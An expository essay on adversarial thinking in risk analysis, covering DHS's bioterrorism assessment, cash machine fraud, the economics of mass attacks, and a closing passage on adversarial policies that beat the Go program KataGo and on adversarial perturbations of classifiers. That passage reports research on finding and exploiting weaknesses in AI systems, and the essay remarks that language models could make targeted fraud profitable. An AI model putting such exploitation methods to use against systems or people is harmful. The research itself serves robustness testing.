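DHS disputed much of the review but called most of the recommendations useful. It had already put several of the interim recommendations into the 2008 edition of the assessment. It had also corrected the only mathematical error it accepted, which it said had not affected the results, and had improved how it calculated relative risk with help from a member of the committee. It planned to add wider economic losses in later editions and had budgeted for work on decision models in fiscal year 2009. On its website, DHS promised to adopt all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable".

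Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would alter the committee's conclusion. By its own account, DHS planned the new models of the attacker for the following year, which supports them on the central point. The department's promise also left it to judge which recommendations were credible.

DHS had the better case on some details. The committee had criticised a model of how disease spreads as too complex for the available data. DHS answered that the 2006 assessment used that kind of model only for the 6 contagious agents out of 28, and that the committee had reviewed a version planned for 2008.

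### What the attacker can find out

Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox then showed that the method can mislead a defender even if the experts' probabilities are correct and the attacker never sees them.

In their example, an attacker can afford one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend all the money on one attack, which reduces the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split it between the two, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks whichever attack has the better chance.

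A conventional analyst concludes that the attacker will choose B, and defends against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work, perhaps by testing it. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns it will, and he carries it out. There is a 40 percent chance that he learns it won't, and he tries A instead, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the defender has put everything into B, the expected number of lives saved is

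$$0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000.$$

If the defender has split the money, it is

$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

Splitting is better by 36,000 lives. The experts were right that B succeeds 60 percent of the time, but they should not have concluded that the attacker would certainly choose it. His choice depends on what he knows when he acts, and he may know more by then than the defender does.

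The defender may also not know what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox give the attack probabilities for three possibilities, and the expected losses follow from these. In the last row, the attacker uses A if both attacks will work and does not attack if neither will.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Expected deaths, all money on B | Expected deaths, money split |
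|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss across everything the attacker might know. Defending only B could lead to 342,000 expected deaths, while splitting the money never leads to more than 144,000, so the defender should split it. However, if the attacker knows nothing, splitting the money leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only B.

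The attacker's research does not always affect his choice. If it could only move B's chance of success to 40 or 80 percent, and A's to 25 or 35 percent, he would choose B whatever he learned. The conventional answer would then be right, and the defender would not need a more detailed model.

### Records that point the wrong way

Brown and Cox use invented figures for more than 2,000 attacks by elite and ordinary attackers to show how even a long record of past attacks can mislead.

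| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. B looks harder in the last row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. A defender who cannot tell the two groups apart sees only that row, where A looks four times as likely to succeed. He therefore strengthens the defences against A and expects most attackers who switch to B to fail. If everybody switches to B and each group keeps its success rate for B, the overall share of successful attacks rises from 29 percent to 49 percent.

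Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can occur with machines too. One brand of pump may have the worse record only because operators install it in the harshest places. The defender's mistake is so damaging here because attackers, unlike pumps, move to another site when somebody improves the first one.

The example doesn't explain why elite attackers chose A a thousand times if they succeed 91 percent of the time with B. Perhaps a successful A does more damage or costs less. Eleven attempts are also too few to establish a rate of 91 percent. The example still gives a useful warning that a past success rate reflects both how hard an attack is and who chose to try it. A real defender would also have too few attempts to study and no explanation for the attackers' choices, and might not realize it.

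### Rankings that change the attack

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who reads the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. He picks the third. The ranking will therefore be wrong whatever order the experts choose, because the attacker will not carry out the attacks they rank as most likely.

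A different attacker may not know which attack would work and may trust the experts' judgment. He picks the attack they rate most likely to succeed, so their ranking comes true, as it would have if they had listed the attacks in random order. Officials who checked the forecast against events would think the experts were excellent.

These attackers follow artificially simple rules, and both need to see the ranking. DHS originally classified its 2006 report as secret, which offers some protection. But the ranking was meant to guide spending, and large purchases are hard to hide. A terrorist who knows which vaccines the government has stockpiled can guess much of the list.

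The same visibility can also help the defender, because a strong defence may persuade an attacker to give up. Brown and Cox note that deterrence is important for security but has no role in risk assessment for safety systems. A reactor analyst judges an extra pump only by how often it prevents an accident. An analyst assessing a defence against attackers should also include the attacks it deters, though these are hard to count, like the hijackings that cockpit doors have prevented.

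Deterrence also changes what a defender should keep secret. A hidden defence may surprise an attacker, but it cannot discourage him. A visible one may discourage him if none of his remaining options seems worthwhile, but otherwise it may only send him to a weaker target. Protecting only the most attractive target may therefore achieve little.

Brown and Cox go further and suggest that better-informed attackers may reduce the danger. In their example, they say, the risk is lowest when the attacker can check both attacks, because 28 percent of the time he learns that neither will work and does nothing. Their figures do not support this. With no research he always attacks but succeeds only 60 percent of the time. If he can check both, he attacks less often but succeeds 72 percent of the time overall. Showing an attacker that his plan will fail reduces the risk only if it doesn't lead him to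 one that works.

More practically, they argue that the US government's support for terrorism insurance protects owners from losses and so gives them less reason to strengthen their infrastructure, which may create more attractive targets. They offer no data for this, but the incentive is plausible, and an analyst who treated attacks like storms would have no reason to look for it.

### Dividing the budget

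Golany and colleagues' work on dividing a budget between sites shows how much a spending plan can depend on how the attacker is modeled. As an invented example, suppose an incident would cause damage of 100 at one site and 80 at another. Each unit of money reduces the damage by 5 at the first site or by 4 at the second, and there are 10 units to spend.

If failures are random and 90 percent of them occur at the first site, a unit spent there reduces the expected damage by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A unit spent at the second site reduces it by only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. All the money should therefore go to the first site, which reduces the damage from a failure there to 50 and leaves the damage from a failure at the second site at 80.

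An attacker who sees this plan strikes the second site. To reduce the worst he can do, the defender should spend $x$ units on the first site so that the two are equally damaging:

$$100 - 5x = 80 - 4(10 - x)$$

The solution is $x = 60/9$, or about 6.7. The second site gets the other 3.3, and the damage is 66.7 at either one.

| Plan | Damage at first site | Damage at second site | Expected damage from chance | Damage from an attacker who sees the plan |
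|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 50 | 80 | 53 | 80 |
| 6.7 and 3.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Hedging against an attacker increases the expected damage by 13.7 if the danger is only chance, and reduces it by 13.3 if the attacker is real. Hedging is therefore better if the probability that an incident is a deliberate attack, rather than an accident, is more than about 51 percent. A planner who refused to estimate this probability could not tell whether hedging was the better choice.

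The committee proposed a larger version of this calculation for bioterrorism. The defender first chooses a set of investments $d$, such as vaccines, which the attacker can see. The attacker then chooses the attack $a$ that does the most damage. Finally the defender responds with a measure $m$, using only what is already in place. If $D$ is the damage before the response and $M$ is the amount the response prevents, the defender looks for

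$$\min_d\, \max_a\, \min_m \left(D_{d,a} - M_{d,a,m}\right).$$

The model recalculates the attacker's best attack for every set of investments, so nobody has to guess the probability that the attacker chooses anthrax. This also keeps the model from overstating the benefit of a vaccine that only moves the attack to another germ.

### The case for keeping the probabilities

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues defended using probability to assess terrorism risk. Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment for DHS, so he was partly defending his own work, just as Brown was continuing the committee's argument. Bennett and his colleagues wrote that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, and that a probability for a terrorist's choice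 is no different in this respect from one for an earthquake.

This argument is stronger than Brown and Cox make it look. A spectator at a chess match can sensibly give odds on the next move even though the player chooses it deliberately, because the odds describe the spectator's uncertainty and don't imply that the player chooses at random. Likewise, an intelligence analyst who gives a terrorist group a 10 percent chance of choosing anthrax may already have considered the group's aims, skills and likely view of the defences.

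DHS said that its analysts had done this. According to the department, committee member Stephen Pollock agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that an analyst could build the adversary's intelligence into a single probability. The final report did not reflect his view. DHS also asked Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst, to poll leading specialists, including Vicki Bier and Ralph Keeney. They reported that using event trees for terrorism was at best reasonable and at worst open to debate. The department commissioned the poll for its own rebuttal, so it warrants some caution, but it does show that the committee's view was not a consensus in the field.

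Even Brown and Cox's first example relies on probability. They multiplied the chance of each choice by its result to show that splitting the money saves 576,000 lives. A conventional analyst who knew that the attacker could test B would have used the same 60 and 40 percent and reached the same answer. An analyst who is unsure whether the attacker can run the test can assign a probability to that too. Defending B saves 540,000 lives whether or not he can. Splitting the money saves 480,000 if he cannot and 576,000 if he can, so splitting is better if the chance that he can is above 62.5 percent. The example is therefore evidence that experts can go wrong by forgetting to ask what the attacker might learn, not that it is wrong to assign probabilities to a person's choices.

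DHS also objected strongly to the assumption that terrorists find the most damaging attack. A biological attack has many steps, and it is often not obvious which early choices will lead to the most deaths. Even after years of work on computer models, the US government could not always predict the consequences. A terrorist group would know less, so a realistic model would need to include the damage the group *expects* to cause. DHS doubted that anybody could obtain that information.

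The committee answered that planning for the most capable attacker is conservative, because the defender suffers less damage than the model predicts if real terrorists want something else or choose badly. That is correct about the damage but leaves out the wasted resources. In the two-site example, a defender who prepares for an attacker who never comes gives up 13.7 points of protection against accidents. Money spent defending against the deadliest virus an expert could engineer is similarly wasted if terrorists would really use a simple poison.

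The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised DHS from the opposite side. It said that the department's process emphasised high-consequence scenarios and took little account of what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities. It also complained that the results did not show how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other terrorism or with natural disease. A pure worst-case model would be open to the same complaints.

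### Letting the defence change the odds

Ezell and colleagues thought that no single method, including event trees, was likely to be enough for such a new problem, and they argued for combining probabilities with models of how the attacker decides. The committee's published recommendation was similar. Its draft had called event trees, as DHS used them, the "wrong framework", but the published version asked DHS to explore other models in addition to them. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the final report, concedes that each of its alternatives may be inadequate alone.

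A method for doing this had existed since 2002. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, start with what a terrorist group wants. For each type of attack, American experts estimate how likely the group thinks it is to succeed and how much it would value success, and multiply the two. The probability that the group chooses attack $i$ is then its share of the total:

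$$P(i) = \frac{U_i}{\sum_k U_k}$$

Here $U_i$ is the expected value of attack $i$ to the group. If three attacks have values of 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 percent. If a new defence halves the first attack's chance of success, its value falls to 3, and the probabilities become about 43, 43 and 14 percent. The model thus predicts that the group will sometimes switch to a different attack, which a model with fixed probabilities cannot predict.

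It also does not assume that the group always finds its best option. Paté-Cornell and Guikema explain that if the Americans knew the group's preferences for certain, they could give its favourite attack a probability of one. Spreading the probability over several attacks partly reflects what the Americans don't know. But real groups may not choose in the proportions the formula gives. Experts still have to guess what terrorists value, and the numbers in the published illustration are fictitious.

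The committee was right about the 2006 assessment on the main dispute. However carefully an analyst chooses a probability of 10 percent for anthrax, it describes the attacker's response to today's defences. It is little help in predicting what he will do after the government buys a vaccine, and the assessment was supposed to guide such purchases. Pollock's point does not remove this difficulty unless the analysts estimate new probabilities for every purchase under consideration, which would be an enormous amount of work because the tree contains thousands of probabilities.

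The committee's alternatives also need event trees. Whether a culture grows, whether the wind carries spores towards a crowd and whether a detector works are chance events, even when a terrorist has set them in motion. In the decision tree that the committee recommended, the terrorist decides some stages and probabilities govern the rest. The committee's critics could reasonably say that this improved the event tree rather than replaced it. DHS could have kept much of its work and changed the 12 stages that the attacker decides.

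The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. It is a relatively cheap way to find attacks that experts have overlooked, and the players make human mistakes that a mathematical model leaves out. It provides no method for dividing money among the weaknesses the players find.

Brown and Cox would spend less effort on guessing where terrorists will strike and more on resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly after damage. They point out that the important question about a substation in an electricity grid is whether its loss could black out a region, as an accident did in the north-eastern United States in 2003, not whether someone will attack it. Spare capacity can prevent such a blackout whatever caused the damage. Hospital beds and trained staff are similarly useful against most of the 28 agents and in an ordinary epidemic.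 A terrorist who learns about them cannot make them useless by switching germs, as he could with a vaccine, although he might attack the hospitals.

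## Cash machines, where ordinary mistakes did more harm than clever attacks

The committee that reviewed the US bioterrorism assessment thought it conservative to plan for the most capable attacker. The engineers who secured cash machines had also planned for a very capable attacker, but thieves still stole from bank customers, mostly by methods that required no codebreaking skill.

### Phantom withdrawals

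In 1992 a group of British bank customers sued to recover money from cash machine withdrawals they said they had not made. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), 2,000 people sought £2 million from 13 banks. Anderson, a research student at the time of the lawsuit, was their expert witness. To find out how the machines failed, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, went through victims' statements and searched the literature. He published the results in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993).

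The banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that their friends or relatives had robbed them. They argued that a computer security problem would scatter false withdrawals at random around the country, while most of the disputed ones happened near the customer's home or work. This argument works only if the cause has to be a random failure. A thief who works at the local branch also uses the local machines, so the banks were treating a sign of theft by their own staff as proof that customers had been careless.

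In Hastings, for example, a clerk issued an extra card for a housewife's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The statements the bank posted to her left out any item that had already appeared on a statement from a cash machine, and the clerk used this to hide the thefts. When she complained, the bank did not believe her. It discovered the thief only because he confessed.

### What the banks had prepared for

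A bank could compute a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key and taking four digits of the result. Anyone who obtained this key could forge a card for any account, so designers concentrated on protecting it. They sold banks tamper-resistant computers to hold the keys. When a bank installed a machine, two officials each brought half of another key, which protected the PIN key while it was sent to the machine. Designers wanted to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two employees conspired. Anderson traces this threat model to military thinking of the 1970s, which assumed an opponent with the skills of a government signals agency.

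Real thieves used much simpler methods. Two men convicted at Winchester stood in queues, watched people type their PINs and picked up their discarded receipts, which showed the full account number. The men then copied the numbers onto blank cards. One make of machine paid out ten banknotes to anybody who typed a 14-digit test sequence. One bank abolished the rule that two people had to control unissued cards and PINs together, saying it wanted to cut costs. It saved no money because it did not cut staff, and losses rose tenfold.

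Some banks made PINs easier to guess. A thief with a stolen card and three guesses should have about 1 chance in 3,333 of guessing a four-digit PIN. In 1992 one bank suggested that customers hide their PIN in a grid of letters with four rows and ten columns, and keep the grid beside their card. A customer with the PIN 2256 might choose the word "blue", write *b* in the second column of the first row, *l* in the second column of the second row, *u* in the fifth column of the third row and *e* in the sixth column of the fourth row, then fill the other squares with random letters. But such a grid may contain only about two dozen four-letter words, so a thief who looks for words has about 1 chance in 8 of finding the PIN in three guesses.

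Anderson also listed weaknesses in the encryption equipment, the problem its makers worried about most. Only two of these weaknesses had led to losses, and he thought both could equally be counted as mistakes by the banks that used the equipment. Researchers at a Canadian bank had estimated that a thief could find a key shared between banks by trying every possibility, but this would take about £30,000 of specialist computer time, while picking up a receipt costs nothing.

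In an attack tree, where the attacker takes the easiest branch, the receipts would have been an obvious weakness. The designers had planned for the most sophisticated attack rather than the worst case, and had assumed that the banks would make no mistakes elsewhere.

Anderson's evidence is limited because he was working for the plaintiffs and collected cases without measuring how much each cause contributed to total losses. If a programmer had stolen a PIN key and used it sparingly, the victims would have reported the same kind of unexplained withdrawal as everyone else. Anderson also notes that organised crime in many countries ignored cash machines for years, but had a dramatic effect once it took an interest. A bank that had prepared only for the frauds on record would not have been ready for that. But better encryption would not have helped the housewife in Hastings, and the mistakes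 Anderson describes were common enough that banks should have fixed them first.

### Why a dog's name can be a safe password

People with weak security often come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, cites a survey in which 20 percent of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked each year below 5 percent. If each person's security were only as strong as its weakest link, far more users should have been victims.

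Florêncio and Herley explain the gap by the way most internet criminals work. They use one method on millions of people and need to make a profit overall. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the method works on user $i$, $G_i$ the gain if it does, $s$ the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft, and $C(N)$ the cost of attacking $N$ users. The expected profit is

$$(1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i G_i - C(N).$$

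Suppose that 1 percent of customers use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent of those customers, and that it can find the bank username for 1 percent of the remainder. The attack then works on one customer in a million. If 100 criminals each try it on the same million customers, they all get into the same account. If that account holds $100, they earn an average of $1 each.

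The customer is safe because most other people chose differently, and the criminals would have to pay to try everyone to find those who made the same choice. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-efforts defence. Everybody can therefore be careless, as long as they are careless in different ways.

The figure of one in a million is right only if the three kinds of carelessness are independent, which is doubtful. People who post about their dog may also use the same username everywhere. If a tenth of the customers with a dog's name as their password were also careless in the other two ways, the attack would open 1,000 accounts in a million, and each criminal would earn $1,000, which might pay for the program. Florêncio and Herley's argument explains why many weaknesses go unused, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular weakness will go unused.

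Criminals may also ignore a weakness only because they have an easier option. Researchers had found a way to use a stolen European chip card without knowing its PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to bother, since they could use American cards in Europe without defeating that protection. But the easier option may disappear. British banks correctly expected chip and PIN to reduce fraud in shops but, according to *The Iterated Weakest Link*, did not foresee how quickly criminals would start using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection.

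### Advice that only gets longer

A precaution that takes a minute a day uses about six hours a year, worth about $60 to a user who values an hour at $10. If it removes a 5 percent yearly chance of losing $200, it saves $10 a year on average. Herley (2016) concludes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that protecting against all attacks is appropriate in high-assurance settings but "entirely inappropriate" for financial crime aimed at two billion internet users.

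Such precautions are hard to get rid of once experts have recommended them, because no observation can show that one is unnecessary. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence is sufficient, which can justify adding another precaution. To refute the claim that a defence is necessary, somebody would have to find a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that a thief will eventually guess it.

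The difficulty is smaller if the claim has a time limit, as Herley's argument allows. A bank can give an extra login code to a random half of its customers and test whether the other half lose their accounts more often within a year. This test works well when criminals attack everybody. The owner of a single refinery would learn almost nothing from it, and for a similar reason the clean record of American train brakes was weak evidence that they were safe.

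### Targets that are worth a search

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that require work on each victim. An attacker who works on victims individually reaches far fewer of them, so he needs richer ones and a way to identify them. A refinery's safety controller and a bank's PIN key are obviously valuable, and the intruders at Petro Rabigh spent months getting into one plant. Owners of such targets cannot rely on a crowd of other users to make an attack unprofitable, so they need to look for the weakest link in their defences.

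The number of people in that position depends on the cost of a search. Suppose a thief spends $20 worth of time studying each person's traces online, and one attempt in 1,000 leads to a theft of $5,000. He steals an average of $5 per person, so he loses $15 on each. If software can do the same work for $1, he makes an average profit of $4 per person and can try it on everybody.

Artificial intelligence could reduce the labour that attacks require in this way. In 2011 Florêncio and Herley doubted that criminals could profit much from trying stolen Facebook passwords at banks, partly because nobody could practically read through a thousand accounts for hints about each victim's bank username. A language model can do that kind of reading. Many weak passwords may have been safe only because checking them took human labour, so the low rate of harm before such models is a poor guide to the rate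 after them.

Banks can respond without asking customers to do anything. If a bank stops 90 percent of fraudulent transfers, the thief's average gain in the example falls to 50 cents, and even a thief using the cheap software loses money. Raising $s$ also works against every method of getting into the account, including ones nobody has thought of. It does little when the harm is something other than lost money, such as an explosion at a plant.

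### An accident board for intrusions

Anderson wanted security engineers to copy how aviation learns from crashes. Experts from the airline, the manufacturer, the insurer and the pilots' union take part in the inquiry after a crash, and flying instructors pass on its findings. He thought this was perhaps the main reason the risk of dying on a flight was only about one in a million. Banks had no such system, and the Winchester thieves used discarded receipts several years after a dismissed technician in New York had stolen over $80,000 with the same trick.

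He proposed that designers list every known way similar systems had failed and explain how the new design dealt with each. Certifiers would then test whether staff with ordinary skills could operate it, and would receive reports of all later incidents. But British banks had little reason to look for failures while they could blame the customer. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating, which gave them a reason to investigate. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

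The United States later tried something similar for computer intrusions in general. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, describes a federal advisory body loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. President Biden ordered the advisory body's creation in 2021. Its members came from government and private companies, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

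The board published three reviews. The 2022 review examined Log4j, a free software component used in a huge number of programs, and found that attackers had exploited its serious flaw less than many experts had predicted, which fits Florêncio and Herley's argument. The 2023 review described how Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into large companies with simple methods such as tricking employees. The 2024 review covered intruders linked to China who read senior American officials' email by using a stolen Microsoft key to forge proof of identity, much as a thief with a PIN key could forge bank cards. The board called the intrusion preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

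On 20 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The department's AI Safety and Security Board also lost its members, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). SecureWorld reports that the review board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of attacks on American telecom companies. Senators asked for the board to be restored, Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. In September 2025 Greene described the board's future as undecided.

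Even a permanent board would have a problem that most air accident investigators don't. Thieves can learn from a published failure, just as they can from a published ranking of likely attacks, whereas publishing the cause of an accidental fault doesn't make it more likely to recur. One bank printed the 14-digit test sequence in its branch manual. Three years later a sudden run of thefts began, and it lasted until every bank with that machine had disabled the sequence. Air accident reports carry the same risk when the cause was deliberate. The BEA's report on Germanwings, for example, explains how a pilot can keep the cockpit door locked.

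Secrecy also does harm. The bank that was the Winchester thieves' main victim stopped printing full account numbers only in 1992, after Anderson repeated the fraud on television. In a 2003 message reposted as *Something Else to Worry About*, he wrote that Citibank was asking the High Court to block disclosure of flaws that let bank insiders find out customers' PINs. The people best placed to exploit those flaws already worked for banks, so secrecy would have done more to hide the flaws from customers and their lawyers than from attackers.

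Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that immediately disclosing software flaws to the public made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more systems, but slightly reduced the total number of attacks. They think this is because defenders also hurried. They suggest telling the software's maker and trusted security companies first, so that customers have some protection before the details are public.

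That is a good compromise when the repair is quick, as it was for the receipts. It is harder to apply to the American railways, which may not finish replacing the vulnerable brake radios until the 2030s. Investigators can still publish the cause early, so that other designers avoid it, and hold back the working details for a limited time. The 20-year gap between the first report of the brake weakness and the public warning was much too long.

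## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a searching opponent

Researchers can run a program that plays the board game Go against thousands of ordinary opponents and thousands that search for its weaknesses, then compare the results. Nobody could do the same with honest customers and thieves at a cash machine in 1992. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures an opponent's connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

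### How strong KataGo is

KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. KataGo gets stronger with more search, which is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined per move.

The evidence of its strength was at first indirect. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo soon overtook ELF OpenGo. From games between programs, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the KataGo of 2022 with 512 visits was over 600 points above the best human on the Elo scale, which converts results into ratings. A player with a 600-point lead should score

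$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-600/400}} \approx 0.97,$$

or 97 percent. The estimate assumes that strength is transitive, so that a program that beats ELF OpenGo will also beat the people ELF OpenGo beats.

A more direct test came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin chose the handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game and won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the gap may be smaller than they believed. Shin said he still wasn't confident he could win consistently with two.

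### An opponent trained against one player

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it started to win. It used only its own moves from these games as training data. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

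The attacker in this threat model could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. During a game, the attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker first found a weakness in how KataGo ended games. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker led KataGo to pass while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

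The researchers then trained a new attacker against the corrected KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker slowly encloses from outside and captures, deciding the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person who had played Go for a few months could see the danger and save the ring.

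The results against KataGo without the rule about passing were as follows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. In five positions that KataGo had misplayed with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

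The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it in both games they played. After it had played more than 2,300 games against the public, an online Go server ranked it at about beginner level. So novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A single scale of strength cannot describe these results. KataGo's rating predicted its results well against people who play Go normally, but not against this opponent.

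People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server, without a computer's help. By playing for the ring, he also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. The best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo by playing well. The two men faced different versions, and the developers had worked on the weakness in between, but that can hardly account for an eleven-stone difference.

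Pelrine also beat another leading program, Leela Zero, so an attacker can practise on a free program and use what he learns against one he cannot examine. Without retraining, the attacking program did less well, winning only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

### Why random tests miss the weakness

KataGo had played about 57 million training games against itself without learning to protect ring-shaped groups of stones. The attacker learned to exploit them in about 1 million games. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it judge these groups badly and that the groups are normally very rare. The researchers found support for the first suggestion by changing a single stone, which broke a ring without affecting who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

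Wang and colleagues also tried opponents that played by simple rules. One played random legal moves, and another played random legal moves near the edge of the board. The edge player won 45 percent of its games as White when KataGo used no search, mostly because White gets bonus points for moving second. But none of the simple opponents did well once KataGo used even four visits of search. A tester who relied on random play would have concluded that a tiny amount of search made KataGo safe.

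The mathematics is clearest for a linear classifier, a program that multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on whether the total is above zero. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight is 1 and the total is 100. An opponent who lowers every input by 0.01 brings the total down to zero. If chance instead raises or lowers each input by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only

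$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1.$$

Random changes must be about 1 per input, a hundred times larger than the opponent's, to move the total by 100. Even then, they change the answer only about one time in six. With random changes of 0.1, ten times what the opponent needs, a tester would almost certainly see no wrong answers in a billion trials.

In general, let $f(x)$ be the total and $\lVert w \rVert$ the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The smallest disturbance that changes the answer has length

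$$r_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad\text{while}\qquad r_{\text{random}} \approx \sqrt{d}\; r_{\text{chosen}}.$$

The square root appears because a random disturbance spreads its length over $d$ independent directions, and only one of them affects the total. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, and the square root of that is about 388, so random noise has to be about 388 times as large as a chosen disturbance to change the total by the same amount.

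*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that, in an example with 2,500 inputs, random noise must be at least 15 times larger than an adversarial perturbation. This bound is lower than 50, the square root of 2,500, because the paper counts noise as sufficient once it changes 1 percent of the answers.

An opponent doesn't need to control every direction of the disturbance. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the factor falls from $\sqrt{d}$ to $\sqrt{d/m}$ if the opponent can choose the disturbance freely within $m$ randomly selected directions out of $d$. The same is true of the example with 10,000 inputs.

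| What changes the inputs | Change to each affected input | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent who controls all 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Opponent who controls 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance | about 1 | 100 |

An opponent who controls 1 percent of the inputs needs a disturbance ten times the minimum, which is still only a tenth of the size required of a random disturbance. Controlling 1 percent of the directions also reduces the factor for the image from 388 to 10.

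This picture applies only when there are many inputs. For a machine with two sensors, the factor is only about 1.4, and random testing is nearly as good as a deliberate search. The boundary between the two answers must also be flat. A neural network's boundary curves, so the factor of 388 is a reasonable guide only where the boundary is nearly flat around the image in question. Finally, the opponent must be able to change the inputs by any small amount. In Go, he can only add one stone at a time, and KataGo moves after each.

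Random play still misses the ring for a similar reason. If an attack required 20 particular moves in order, with 200 legal moves to choose from each time, random play would produce it about once in 10⁴⁶ games. The real attack can succeed in many different ways, so random play would produce it much more often than that, but a tester would still wait a very long time.

Experiments with simpler games also suggest that an adversary's advantage over random failure grows with the size of the problem. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the moves available to programs that have learned small versions of poker. This was 2.2 times as effective as removing moves at random in a game with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531.

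### Three defences

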